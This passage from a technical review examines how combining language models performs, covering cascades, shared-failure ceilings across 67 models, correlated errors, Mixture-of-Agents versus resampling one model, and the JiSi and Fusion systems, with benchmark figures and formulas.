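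SimpleQA and Tau2 are better evidence for cascading, because the system outscored every member on both. So did FrugalGPT when Huang and colleagues ran it on the same questions, with 57.55% on SimpleQA and 75.00% on Tau2. Avengers-Pro, which selects a model before any answer is generated, scored 54.78% and 69.05%. Checking an answer before deciding seems to help on these tasks, though the Tau2 gain is small. The percentages imply about 84 test tasks, so the system solved four more than GPT-5.

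Higher spending can't explain the whole gain. At a cheaper setting, the system scored 67.29%, which was 2.17 points above GPT-5, and cost 31.6% less. Part of the gain might come from making more attempts, since the comparisons don't include a system that asks GPT-5 up to three times and decides after each answer whether to stop. The results also come from a single random split of the questions, so their margin of error is unclear.

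### Chains of three or more models

FrugalGPT used three models, and Huang and colleagues allowed three calls, but Bouchard found that a third model rarely helps. Bouchard used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, factual questions and code. For each of 500 budgets, he searched for the best chain and thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half. He repeated this for 50 random splits and nine deferral scores.

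Averaged over budgets, cascades of at most two models scored 2.1 to 8.2 points higher than the best single model within the same budget. At most budgets the best member is too expensive to use for every question, so the cascades were usually compared with a weaker model. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. In the worst case, allowing five models lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

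Longer chains have more thresholds to set, and thresholds that suit one half of the questions may not suit the other. This overfitting is only part of the problem, because a third model still added little when Bouchard chose and tested the chains on the same questions, which removes that disadvantage. The gain was at most half a point at nearly every budget on four of the five benchmarks.

The other part is the confidence score. A useful score is low when the current model is wrong and the next one would be right. A score that is low simply because a question is hard also sends on questions that the next model will fail. Bouchard derives a formula for this effect. For two models, the cascade's average gain over passing on the same share of questions at random is

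p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs of the first model's score for predicting whether the first and the second model are right. The average runs over all possible shares of questions passed on. With the 60% and 80% models from the earlier example and an A₁ of 0.8, the gain is 7.2 points if the score reveals nothing about the second model (A₂ = 0.5). If the score also predicts the second model's success, with an A₂ of 0.7, the gain falls to 4.0 points.

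Bouchard then simulated much better confidence scores, with an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, allowing a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit shrank when the scores also reflected how many of the other models failed on the question. When this influence was strongest, allowing a third model lost 0.04 to 0.15 points, even though the AUROC for the current model was still 0.9. The experiments did not include checks that need extra calls, such as agreement among repeated answers, so a third model might be more useful with those.

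## How often sixty-seven models fail on the same question

Josef Chen tested pools of up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong.

### The ceiling and the oracle gain

If all members fail on the same questions, a share β of the total, a system that selects among their answers must fail on those questions too, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. The oracle reaches this ceiling because it is right whenever any member is right. The ceiling also applies to a debate between models if the final answer is one that a member gave. Chen notes that the ceiling already appears in Kuncheva's 2004 book on combining classifiers, as the accuracy of the oracle.

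The oracle gain follows from the same reasoning. Some of the best member's mistakes are on questions that another member answers correctly, and the oracle corrects all of these. The rest are on questions that every member gets wrong, and the oracle can't correct any of them. They make up a share β of all questions, so

oracle gain = best member's error rate − β.

On MATH-500, the most accurate of the 67 models was wrong on 16.4% of the questions, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2%. The formula gives an oracle gain of 11.2 points, from the best model's accuracy of 83.6% to the oracle's 94.8%.

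A low β is favorable for combining models, because it means that for almost every question, at least one model in the pool gives the right answer. The oracle gain is small when β is close to the best member's error rate, since the other models then fail on nearly all the questions that the best member gets wrong.

Chen also describes a test, called a certificate, that a buyer can run before building a combined system. The buyer takes a sample of questions with every member's graded answers and counts how many questions all the members failed. A standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, turns this count into a lower limit on the true β. At the chosen level of confidence, no selecting system can beat the best member by more than

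(1 − lower limit on β) − best member's accuracy.

For MATH-500 the lower limit is 3.0%, so the largest possible gain is 97.0 − 83.6 = 13.4 points, assuming the best member's accuracy is exact. A buyer who needs more than 13.4 points to cover the extra cost can give up the plan. Needing a smaller gain doesn't justify going ahead, because a real router may achieve almost none of the possible gain. The certificate is free only if the graded answers already exist, and counting the questions that every model failed requires knowing the right answers, although Chen says that the certificate costs nothing and needs no labels.

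### Why pairwise correlation cannot determine β

Developers often judge how varied a pool is by the error correlation ρ between pairs of models. With two models, ρ and the error rates e₁ and e₂ are enough to calculate how often both fail:

β = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

With three models they are not enough. The table shows two invented pools, each answering four true-or-false questions.

| Question | Models wrong in the first pool | Models wrong in the second pool |
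|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | D, E and F |
| 2 | A and B | D |
| 3 | A and C | E |
| 4 | B and C | F |

Every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and any two models in the same pool are both wrong on exactly one. Independent errors would overlap at the same rate, so ρ is zero for every pair in both pools. But β is zero in the first pool and 25% in the second. Chen proves the general point with an example in the same proportions, and notes that the mathematics is an old result in probability.

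The pool with the higher ceiling has the less accurate majority vote. The first pool has a ceiling of 100%, but its vote scores only 25% because two wrong models outvote the right one on questions 2 to 4. The second pool's vote scores 75%, which equals its ceiling. Therefore ρ doesn't predict a vote's accuracy, and a low β doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

All the members of a pool may fail together because of a common cause, such as an ambiguous question or a misconception that is widespread in their training data. In Chen's model of this, a question defeats every member with probability π. On all other questions, each member fails independently with probability α. For m members,

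β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose π is 5% and α is 20%. Each model then has an error rate of 24%, and ρ is only 0.17. Three models fail together on 5.8% of questions and ten on 5.0%, so the seven extra models hardly help. If the models had the same error rate but independent errors, three would fail together on 1.4% of questions and ten almost never.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a different model of shared errors, in which difficulty varies by degrees. Each member j gets a score

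Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ,

where U is common to all members and ξⱼ belongs to one member. Both are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and a member is wrong when its score is below a threshold. Here ρ is the correlation between scores, not between recorded errors. A low U makes a question hard for everyone, but each member keeps some chance of getting it right. In a large enough pool, somebody almost always does, so β approaches zero.

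Even then, adding models can't make a vote perfect. For true-or-false questions answered by very many models of accuracy *a*, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best possible decision rule has an error rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* at 80% and ρ at 0.5, the rule gets about 12% of questions wrong. Most of the models answer those questions incorrectly, though a few get them right.

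Chen fitted this kind of statistical model to the 67 language models' answers on MATH-500. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the questions, but all 67 failed on 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving every pair of language models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. In random subsets of the pool, the prediction was exact for two language models and fell further short as the subset grew, as expected if there are questions that every language model fails. An earlier version of Chen's analysis found a 32-fold difference because it used the correlation between recorded errors (0.53) instead of the correlation between scores (0.78), which the statistical model requires.

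The common cause may instead be a fault in the benchmark or its grading. If a reference answer is wrong, or the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its form, every model fails however large the pool is. For programming problems, Chen reduced this risk by keeping only those whose published solution passed the grader. MATH-500 has only 17 questions that every model failed, so five grading faults among them would lower β from 5.2% to 3.6%.

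### Joint failures in mathematics, code and science

Chen measured β on several tasks. The pools differ in size, partly because some models didn't complete every task.

| Task | Models | Questions that all models failed | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
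| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond with answer options | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA-Diamond without answer options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Mix of four easier benchmarks | 15 | 16 of 480 | 3.3% | 1.9–5.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice on many subjects) | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1–6.4% |

The intervals are wide because joint failures are rare. On code, the ceiling could be anywhere from 82% to 97%. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the company KAIKAKU. Chen has released the graded results and the analysis scripts, so others can check the calculations, but another group would have to collect new answers to confirm the rates.

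The MATH-500 ceiling also depends on how the models were set up. Chen excluded versions built purely for long reasoning from the 67 models, so that answers would fit within a token limit. A perfect selector could reach 94.8% with those 67 models, while in Teng-Ruei Chen's separate routing experiment, two models that write out long reasoning each scored 96.1%. The comparison is rough, because the 94.8% covers only 330 of the 500 questions and the two studies graded answers separately. Still, it suggests that letting one model reason for longer can improve accuracy more than perfect selection among dozens of models that don't.

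On multiple-choice GPQA, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, so the ceiling is 100% and the oracle gain is 15.4 points. As in Li and colleagues' pool of small models, part of this gain may come from lucky guesses among the four options.

Chen therefore removed the options and asked the same questions again. Five language models judged by majority vote whether each free-text answer matched the reference answer. On 12.7% of the questions, all 18 models failed. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Since the questions were otherwise the same, the options had helped the models find right answers.

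The rate depends on how many judges must accept an answer for it to count as correct. If all of them must, β rises to 24.1%, and if one is enough, it falls to 3.8%. Chen dropped questions for which any model's answer was missing. Those were mostly hard, so the remaining 79 questions are easier than the full set, and the true rate is probably higher than 12.7%.

Models can also fail together on multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 older models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, or about 1.3%. Each of these 160 questions had ten options. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 models did so on six others.

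### Four routers and 455 votes

Chen could train routers only on the easier mix, because the larger runs had not stored the text of the questions. The best member scored 92.3% on this mix, and the oracle gain was 4.4 points. On the questions held back for testing, the best router, a simple classifier based on a question's words and subject, scored 90.6%, and the best member scored 90.1%. This half-point difference is the 9% of the oracle gain mentioned earlier, and the interval for that percentage runs from −67% to 50%.

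The other three routers did worse. One predicted each model's chance of success with a more elaborate method and finished below the best member by 9% of the oracle gain. Another predicted directly which model would be best and finished below the best member by 127% of the oracle gain. The third, the language model GPT-5-mini, gained nothing because it sent every question to the best member.

These results don't show that routing fails in general. The interval for the best router easily includes the 13% and 17% of the oracle gain that Avengers-Pro and Avengers recovered in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Those routers learned from thousands of questions, while Chen's whole mix has 480. The results also don't show how a router would do on the harder mathematics, code and science questions, where the oracle gain was 9.6 to 15.4 points.

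On average, the 455 three-model votes scored 10 points below their best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on the easier mix. Many trios combine models of very different accuracy, which lets two weaker models outvote a strong one. Trios with less correlated errors did somewhat better on MMLU-Pro, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

### Shared mistakes and shared difficulty

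*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often models make the same mistakes, covering more than 350 models. For every pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

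When two models both failed, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A buyer who picks the leading model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected. These figures can't be converted into β because they measure how often models agree when both fail, not how often both fail.

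Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is surprising. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, their errors look correlated even if neither model influences the other and they share no particular flaw. Jo and colleagues re-analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

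But the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes made questions look hard, and the correlation vanished. It returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can make any pattern of answers look independent. The data therefore can't show how much of the agreement comes from difficulty and how much from similarity between the models.

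This dispute doesn't affect Chen's ceiling, because β is a count of joint failures, whatever their cause. But the cause matters when deciding what to add to the pool. If the questions are simply hard, the pool needs a stronger model. If the members share a misconception, a model of the same strength that learned from different data might help.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure difficulty without using the models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

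Kohli measured the difficulty of each pair by how much people disagreed about it. Even after adjusting for difficulty, independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel scored 72.0%. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% when the pairs were divided more finely. This could understate the role of difficulty, because the pairs that people find hard may not be the ones that models find hard. However, in about half of the wrong answers to the 51 pairs, a model saw a contradiction where most people saw none, which suggests a shared bias.

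Kohli also expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. For k models with an average error correlation φ, it is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine models with φ at 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, practically the same as its best member's 71.8%. On two similar tasks, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than the best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports less overlap, with ten openly available models worth 3.51 independent judges.

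Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which the programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Programmers with similar training tended to misread the specification in the same way.

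In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. They first discarded programs that failed basic checks. The remaining programs passed every test in 88% of cases, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%, so mixing models reduces shared failures. These gains are measured against the average program, so they don't show that a vote beats the best model.

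Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues compared wrong options on multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the models' programs failed. Strong models may tend to choose the same wrong option but make different mistakes in their code. Either way, a developer would have to check for shared errors on the intended task.

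A developer may be able to identify less similar models without a graded test. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests by compressing them. If a program can compress two texts much further together than separately, they share many patterns. After a correction for character frequency, pairs with fewer shared patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it held in the same direction on all ten. Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict.

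### Answers that no member gave

Chen's figures for β are based on the answers that each model gave in the recorded run. Because models answer differently from run to run, they might solve some of the questions that all of them failed if they tried again. A system that asks its members several times can select from more answers, so its ceiling may be higher than the one Chen measured.

An aggregator that writes its own answer can exceed the ceiling even without more attempts from the members. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, the aggregating model found the right answer in 15.5% of cases where all four candidate solutions were wrong. If an aggregator did as well on the 5.2% of MATH-500 questions that all 67 models failed, it would add only 0.8 points to the ceiling. It would probably do worse, because a question that 67 models fail is likely to be harder than one that a single small model fails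 four times. An aggregator could gain more on the 11.2% of questions that the best member gets wrong but another member gets right.

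## Mixture-of-Agents and the case for resampling one good model

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a popular design for aggregation, which the 1 − β ceiling does not limit. The researchers reported that a group of open models beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. All five had positions at Together AI, which sells access to open models, and they ran the open models on its service. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

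### How the layers work

Mixture-of-Agents arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, each answer the user's question without seeing the others' answers. The system then sends the question and all these answers to every model in the second layer. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to write one refined response instead of copying. The new answers then go into the prompts for the third layer. The last layer has a single model, the aggregator, which writes the answer that the user sees.

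If A(i, j) is model j in layer i, x₁ is the user's question and xᵢ is the input to layer i, then

xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕ⱼ A(i, j)(xᵢ) + x₁,

where ⊕ places the layer's answers in the synthesis prompt and + appends the question.

The main version of Mixture-of-Agents has three layers. The same six open models fill the first two, and Qwen1.5-110B writes the final answer, so each question takes 13 calls. A lighter version drops the middle layer and takes seven. Neither version requires extra training, but the user sees no output until all the earlier layers finish.

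### The AlpacaEval result

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 compares the system's response with one from an earlier version of GPT-4 and estimates the probability that it prefers the system's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

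| System | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, GPT-4o as aggregator | 65.7% | 78.7% |
| Mixture-of-Agents, open models only | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| Lighter version | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B alone (best member) | 51.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 43.9% | 33.8% |

With only open models, the system scored 7.6 points above GPT-4o, which was not in its pool, and 13.8 points above WizardLM, its best member. The lead over WizardLM depends on the length correction; without the correction, WizardLM has the higher win rate. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the open system scored 9.25, compared with 8.96 for its best member there and 9.31 for GPT-4 Turbo.

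Wang and colleagues tested whether the aggregator only picks the best proposal by having Qwen1.5-110B choose one of the six proposers' answers. Synthesizing the answers scored well above choosing one. The aggregator's wording also overlapped more with the proposals the judge liked, so the aggregator seems to draw mainly on the better answers. In one example, where the user asked how to become an author, the judge gave the best of the six proposals a 16% chance of beating the reference answer and the combined answer a 33% chance.

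That example also shows the limits of a preference benchmark. There is no single right answer about becoming an author, and a judge may prefer a response that merges six lists of advice because it covers more. A fuller answer to a mathematics problem is no better if the result is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between the benchmark and human evaluations, but people may also reward coverage and style. By early 2025, two versions of Google's Gemma 2 with only nine billion parameters, trained further on preference data, had scored 76.7% and 72.4%. They beat GPT-4o by about 19 and 15 points, though they are unlikely to know more or reason better. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence that judges prefer synthesized answers, but weak evidence that synthesis makes answers more accurate.

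### Six answers from one model

Wang and colleagues compared mixing models with resampling one model in the two-layer version of Mixture-of-Agents. The win rate was 61.3% with six answers from six different models and 56.7% with six answers from one model, so they concluded that a variety of models helps. But the one model appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B, because another of their tests lists the same 56.7% for it. In that test, the score was 63.8% when WizardLM supplied all the answers, higher than with the six-model mixture. Whether mixing beats resampling in this setup therefore depends on which model is resampled.

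Li, Lin and colleagues at Princeton (2025) turned this into a general objection in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, keeps the aggregator and its prompt but takes every proposal from the strongest model. When Qwen1.5-110B combined six answers from WizardLM, the result scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% when it combined six answers from six models. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 with the same 6.6-point gain.

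The size of the gain depends on whose measurements are used. Wang and colleagues had measured 61.3% for the same six-model design, and with their figures for both systems, resampling has an advantage of 2.5 points. The advantage is only 0.3 points over the full three-layer mixture, which Li and colleagues list at 65.4%, and that is less than the variation between runs. However, Self-MoA needs only seven calls, compared with thirteen for the three-layer mixture.

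This version of Self-MoA still combines two models, because WizardLM proposes answers and Qwen1.5-110B aggregates them into the final one. The aggregator matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues kept the six proposers fixed and changed only the aggregator, scores ranged from 41.5% with dbrx-instruct to 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B. WizardLM, the strongest model on its own, reached only 52.9% as the aggregator. The AlpacaEval comparison therefore shows that the proposals need not come from different models, but not that one model can both propose and aggregate as well as two can.

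Li and colleagues had each of the two Gemma versions aggregate four of its own answers, which raised one model's score from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller than the 12.6 points by which the WizardLM and Qwen pair beat WizardLM alone, although the Gemma models started from much higher scores.

In another control, an aggregator selected the most consistent response instead of synthesising a new one. This scored 60.2% with WizardLM's answers and 53.8% with the six-model mixture. Synthesis added five to six points with either set of answers, and using only WizardLM's answers added six to seven points with either method. On this benchmark, at least, synthesis and better answers each help separately.

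### The trade-off between quality and diversity

Li and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off. Answers from different models vary more than repeated answers from one model, so the aggregator has a wider range of answers to combine. But every model other than the best lowers the average quality of the proposals.

To compare the two effects, they used three benchmarks with checkable answers: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short Python programs) and MATH (competition mathematics). For each benchmark, they assembled about 70 sets of six proposed answers. They varied which of three models supplied the answers, as well as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

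The quality q of a set is the average accuracy of its six proposers. Its diversity d is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers the set contains. The score ranges from 1, when all six answers are identical, to 6, when they have nothing in common. It equals exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λ₁ to λ₆ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the answers, after dividing the table by six.

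Li and colleagues then fitted the equation

t = a·q + b·d + c,

where t is the accuracy of the aggregated answers. They measured q and d in standard deviations so that a and b are comparable.

| Benchmark | a (quality) | b (diversity) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive on every benchmark, so more varied proposals help when their quality stays the same. Quality has the larger effect. If a new member lowers the average quality by one standard deviation, diversity has to rise by 1.4 standard deviations on MMLU, 1.7 on MATH and 3.2 on CRUX to make up for it.

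The Vendi score measures how much the answers differ, not whether the models fail on different questions. Two correct solutions worded differently raise it, and so does a higher temperature. The regression therefore can't show how much a system would gain from a member whose errors overlap little with the others', which is the diversity that matters for the oracle gain. It also covers mixtures of only three small models.

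### Three specialist models

Each of those three models was the best on one benchmark: Qwen2-7B on MMLU, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on CRUX and Qwen2-Math-7B on MATH. Such a pool of specialists should suit mixing. Li and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of six proposals, always with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, and compared them with six answers from the specialist for each task.

| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
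|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task | 66.16% | 49.51% | 69.57% |
| Best of 13 mixtures for the task | 68.90% | 47.00% | 67.62% |
| Six answers from the specialist, Qwen2-7B aggregates | 69.01% | 50.75% | 68.42% |
| Six answers from the specialist, which also aggregates | 69.01% | 52.62% | 69.80% |

Resampling the specialist beat every mixture on every task. On CRUX and MATH, no mixture matched even the specialist alone. The aggregator, Qwen2-7B, probably explains part of this. It scores only 36% on CRUX and 54% on MATH by itself, and when it combined six answers from the mathematics specialist, the result was slightly worse than a single answer from that specialist. Li and colleagues did not test the mixtures with a stronger aggregator, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from weak proposals and how much from the weak aggregator.

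The specialist rows also depend on knowing which task each question belongs to. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the fully specialised version scored 63.81% and the best mixture 60.04%, which gives the 3.8-point gain in the paper's abstract. Without that information, a system would have to resample one model for every question. The best overall choice, DeepSeek-Coder, scored 59.69%, and two of the 13 mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Most of the 3.8 points come from sending each question to the right specialist, as a perfect router would. When the task is unknown, mixing and resampling perform about equally well with this pool of models.

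### Members of similar accuracy

If mixing fails because it brings in weaker models, it should do better when the models are about equally good. Li and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 66.40% alone, and Qwen2-7B, which scores 66.16%. Qwen2-7B aggregated the answers in every case. Three answers from each model gave 70.73%, six from Qwen gave 69.01%, and six from Llama gave 71.27%. The mixture did better than resampled Qwen, but it got about 16 fewer questions right out of 3,000 than resampled Llama.

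In another experiment, the system processed 30 answers from Qwen2-7B a few at a time, updating its synthesis as it went. Adding answers from Llama at the end raised accuracy by about two points, while adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about five points weaker on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Chen tested the same idea on much newer models, as part of the study of 67 models. Chen collected nine answers from each of six models with roughly similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, then compared combinations of three different models with three answers from the best one. The mixtures scored 2.7 points higher on average. Chen repeated the comparison 60 times with different splits of the stored answers, and the mixture scored higher every time, by 1 to 5 points.

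Mixing models probably did better because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The error correlation was 0.80 between two answers from the best model and 0.42 between answers from two different models. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, three answers from the best model count as 1.15 independent answers, while three from different models count as 1.63. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was higher (0.59), the advantage of mixing fell to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

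Chen describes the effect only as supported in one setting, with good reason. The 60 repetitions reshuffle the same answers to the same questions, so they don't show that the result would hold on new questions. Chen's tests of this kind used 100 to 200 questions per benchmark, so 2.7 points is a difference of three to five questions. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that was not significant. The models were also rather loosely matched, with accuracies from 74% to 86.5%.

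The two groups may not have compared the same kind of system either. Li and colleagues had a language model write a new answer from the proposals. Chen also calls the single-model system Self-MoA, but the related analyses count votes, so the test probably measures voting. An aggregator, unlike a vote, has to identify the correct answer among conflicting ones, and a small model such as Qwen2-7B may do that badly.

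Resampling therefore has the stronger case when one model is clearly better than the others on the task and the developer knows which one it is. Mixing can do better when the models are about equally accurate, make different mistakes, and their answers go to a vote or an aggregator that can use the differences. Equal accuracy is not enough, as the Llama and Qwen test shows.

### Switching between routing and aggregation

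A system can also decide for each question whether to combine answers at all. *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called JiSi, built from ten open models: five from DeepSeek, two from Qwen, and GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and Intern-S1. Many of the researchers were at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Most of the data came from LLMRouterBench, which some of the researchers had also worked on.

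Like a nearest-neighbour router, JiSi first finds at least 50 past questions similar to the new one and scores each model by its record on them. The three best models answer the question, and the top scorer is also the candidate for aggregator. JiSi then keeps the half of the past questions that best match the new one in wording, the content of the models' answers and the number of tokens they wrote, and scores the models again. Token counts help because a hard problem usually takes more writing than an easy one with similar wording.

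Finally, JiSi drops every model whose new score is below 80% of the highest. If only one model remains, the system returns that model's answer unchanged. Otherwise, the aggregator combines the remaining answers into one. Tang and colleagues added this rule because poor proposals can mislead an aggregator. On one puzzle, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gave the correct answer, 4598, as a proposer, but returned 4599 as the aggregator when it was given its own answer and two wrong ones.

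JiSi was tested on nine benchmarks, with 70% of the questions used as the record of past performance and the other 30% as the test. The last column below shows the averages without SWE-Bench.

| System | Average of nine benchmarks | Average without SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| JiSi | 72.15% | 76.00% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.00% | 77.63% |
| Four answers from the best model for each benchmark, voting | 70.66% | 74.66% |
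| Best member for each benchmark, chosen with hindsight | 70.55% | 74.29% |
| JiSi's router without aggregation | 69.68% | 72.98% |
| Mixture-of-Agents with three models | 67.58% | 71.86% |
| Self-MoA | 66.52% | 73.59% |
| Best member (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 65.59% | 68.71% |

JiSi scored 6.6 points higher than its best member. It also beat Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model from November 2025 that was outside its pool, by 1.15 points. Its lead over Gemini-3-Pro comes entirely from SWE-Bench, where the models had to repair software in a single response without tools. Gemini-3-Pro solved 18.0% of the problems there, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 40.7% and JiSi 41.3%. Without that benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro leads by 1.6 points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 70.0% and JiSi 53.7%.

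The ranking of Self-MoA and Mixture-of-Agents in this comparison also depends on SWE-Bench. Self-MoA scored only 10.0% on it, although the model it resampled could solve about 40% alone, so the synthesis step seems to have broken working fixes. On the other eight benchmarks, Self-MoA led Mixture-of-Agents by 1.7 points, but it had the advantage of knowing which benchmark each question came from and used this to select the model.

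Running the test set cost $63.36 with JiSi and $135.46 with Gemini-3-Pro, a saving of 53%. JiSi makes more calls, but the open models cost much less per token. Tang and colleagues don't report the total cost of asking a single open model each question once, so the saving doesn't show that JiSi is good value compared with one of its own members.

The best evidence on mixing compares JiSi with voting over four answers from one model, which Tang and colleagues say costs about as much. JiSi scored 1.5 points higher, even though the voting system used knowledge of the benchmark that JiSi did not have. About three quarters of that lead comes from two benchmarks, LiveMathBench and Arena-Hard. On LiveMathBench, the percentages imply that JiSi solved two more problems out of 37. On Arena-Hard, a preference benchmark, JiSi scored 88.4% and the voting system 83.7%. The judge for Arena-Hard was DeepSeek-V3-0324,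 one of the ten models in JiSi's pool, and it may favour answers that resemble its own.

Arena-Hard also accounts for about half of the improvement from adding aggregation to JiSi's router. On the other eight benchmarks, aggregation raised the average by 1.3 points. It helped most on mathematics, science and programming questions, and slightly lowered scores on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-Bench.

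## OpenRouter's Fusion on deep research tasks

An aggregator has more useful material to combine when the task is a long research report than when it is a question with one answer. A report can be partly right, and two reports on the same subject usually contain different facts, so a third report written from both can cover more than either. OpenRouter, the company whose automatic router trailed GPT-5 in Li and colleagues' benchmark, sells a system for this called Fusion. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) introduced it on the company's website in May, and *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, also by Thomas, reported newer scores in June. Both sets of scores come from OpenRouter's own tests.

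### How Fusion builds an answer

Fusion sends the user's prompt to a panel of models, which work in parallel and can each search the web and open pages. Once they all finish, another model call compares their answers. It lists the points they agree on, the contradictions, the subjects only some of them covered, the insights only one had, and the blind spots. The aggregator then writes the final answer from this analysis. Mixture-of-Agents has no separate comparison step, so its aggregator works directly from the proposals.

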